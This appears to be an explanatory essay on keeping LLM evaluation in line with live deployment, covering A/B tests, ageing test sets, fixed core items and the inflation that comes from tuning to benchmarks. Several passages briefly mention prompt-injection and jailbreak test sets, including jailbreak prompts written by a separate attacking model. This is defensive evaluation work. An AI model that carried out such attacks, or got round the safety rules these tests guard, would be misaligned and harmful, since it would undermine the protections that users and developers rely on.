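The answer is only part of what a user experiences. Turnbull (2026), a search consultant, argues in *Prefer synthetic traffic over LLM-as-a-judge* that better search rankings often fail to win A/B tests because the evaluation leaves out the page on which the results appear. One bad result matters much more on a phone that shows two results than in a grid of twelve. He now has agents use a copy of the interface and records what they click. This is a practitioner's judgement without measured results, and the simulated users reintroduce the problems described earlier.

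The stored request may also lack context that the live model sees. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) found that a model can answer a question differently when it receives the question alone than when a logged-in user asks it in a session, where the model may have a memory of that user. Answers also varied more between users' sessions than between repeated offline runs. A company whose product remembers its users should therefore store that memory with each test request.

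An A/B test may not test whether higher benchmark scores lead to better results in deployment. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of viewers of a streaming service. Adding recommendation explanations that had passed an LLM judge increased sessions in which people found something to play by 0.3%. The other group saw no explanations, so the result supports including them but doesn't show that higher-scoring explanations work better.

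#### How much history would a company need?

Schultzberg proposes using past changes to decide which new ones can skip the A/B test. For each past change, the company records how much the benchmark score and the online outcome moved. From the relationship between the two, it calculates the risk that a new change with a given score is harmful. In his example, with 200 past changes, a fairly strong relationship and a permitted risk of 10%, this method approves 14% of new changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to an A/B test.

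Random measurement error makes the correlation look weaker than it is. In the same example, the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, but between the measured effects it would be only 0.24. A company that finds a weak correlation in its records should therefore correct for this error before giving up on its benchmark.

A bigger obstacle is the shortage of past changes. If new models arrive every quarter, as they do at T-Tech, collecting 200 model changes would take 50 years. Including prompt edits would help only if they affect users in the same way as model changes. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change in which score and outcome are unrelated within each kind, yet the combined data show a squared correlation of 0.81. In his simulations, one in five rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeds its permitted risk. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) have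 begun to collect this sort of evidence for customer-support agents in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, but most companies will have to use a benchmark only to choose which changes to test online.

A company that starts skipping A/B tests will stop learning whether its benchmark still works, because it no longer sees the outcomes of the changes it approves. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of approved changes to an A/B test anyway.

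### How quickly does a test set age?

No task's share of T-Tech's requests differed by more than three percentage points between two periods. But the largest change, in information extraction, was from 7.7% to 10.7%, a relative increase of almost 40%.

Such shifts have a small effect on an overall score. Across all six categories, 5.9% of requests would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. If a model's pass rates range from 60% in its worst category to 90% in its best, the new mix can change its overall score by at most 0.059 × 30 = 1.8 points. The company can remove this effect entirely by updating the category weights.

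A category's failure rate can change even if its share of requests stays stable, because the requests within it can change. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each misbehaviour while one model was in use. For the typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the quarter of misbehaviours whose rates moved most. OpenAI also altered its system prompts and other settings during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users.

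The team drew its replay sample from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. A longer period still helps with seasonal work, such as the shop's returns in January. New tools, news events and changes in privacy rules can also alter the traffic, and a more capable model may attract requests that don't appear in the old model's logs.

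A company can detect an ageing benchmark by scoring its current model on a fresh sample every month. Since the model is the same, the traffic or the live setup must have changed if the new score differs from the score on the old set by more than sampling error. Automatic checks cost even less to run. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same checks in production as in the test, such as whether the JSON is valid, and investigating when the results diverge. The shop could check the length and refund limit of every live reply this way, although it would have no gold category to compare with.

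### Refreshing the set and keeping a fixed core

Replacing the whole test set keeps it current, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose model A scored 80% on the spring set and model B scores 78% on the summer set. If the summer requests are harder, A might score only 75% on them, which would make B 3 points better. The company can find this out only by running A on the summer set.

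This happened with OpenAI's scores on HealthBench, a public benchmark for health. The GPT-5.4 system card gives that model a score of 62.6%. By the next card, OpenAI had updated its version of the test, and GPT-5.4 scored 55.7% while GPT-5.5 scored 58.4%. A reader who compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier figure would see a loss of 4.2 points instead of a gain of 2.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

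A good compromise is to keep part of the set fixed and replace the rest. A company might keep 500 core items for a year or more and replace another 500 each quarter with new samples from traffic. The core items show how models have improved on the same work, and the new items show how the candidate models do on current traffic. Each quarter, the company runs the old and new models on both parts. It should keep the old models available, or at least run them on the next set before retiring them.

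The core will eventually become too easy. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. A representative core should still keep its easy items, and harder ones can go into a separate set.

### Tuning to the test

A score also becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses it to make decisions. This can happen even if no one trains on the test items, because picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. If a team tries 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.8 points above that version's true level on average.

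T-Tech used its benchmarks in this way when it made T-pro-2.1 by merging three specialised versions of the model. It tried the possible merging orders on several tests, including the in-house Arena. The best order averaged 69.0 on the Arena over five merges, and the others averaged 66.0 and 65.1. The scores for each order had a standard deviation of less than 0.8 points, so a 3-point lead is too large to be luck. The final model scored 69.57, only 0.6 above the average for its order, so chance probably added little to its score. The repeated choices may still have favoured traits that one judge scores highly, which would fit the model's much smaller lead under other judges.

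Fresh items help to reveal whether the team has tuned a model to the core items. Suppose a new model beats the old one by 6 points on the 500 core items and by 1 point on 500 fresh ones. If the models get different results on about 15% of items, each lead has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the 5-point gap between the leads has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points. The gap is therefore just large enough to suggest tuning. A shift in traffic towards the old model's strengths could produce the same gap, so the company should compare the models on similar requests in both sets before drawing that conclusion.

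Test items also have to differ from the training data in the ways that real inputs will. OpenAI notes that its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 came from the same data as the training examples, so they don't measure resistance to new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, a second attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of the prompts in the fixed tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Keeping a company's test templates out of its training data serves the same purpose.

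The safest arrangement is to keep a test set hidden from the team developing the model. A separate group runs it once for each release candidate, reports only the overall result, and counts the runs. Once the developers have seen enough results to start guessing what the set contains, the group can release those items for development and replace them with a new hidden sample of traffic.
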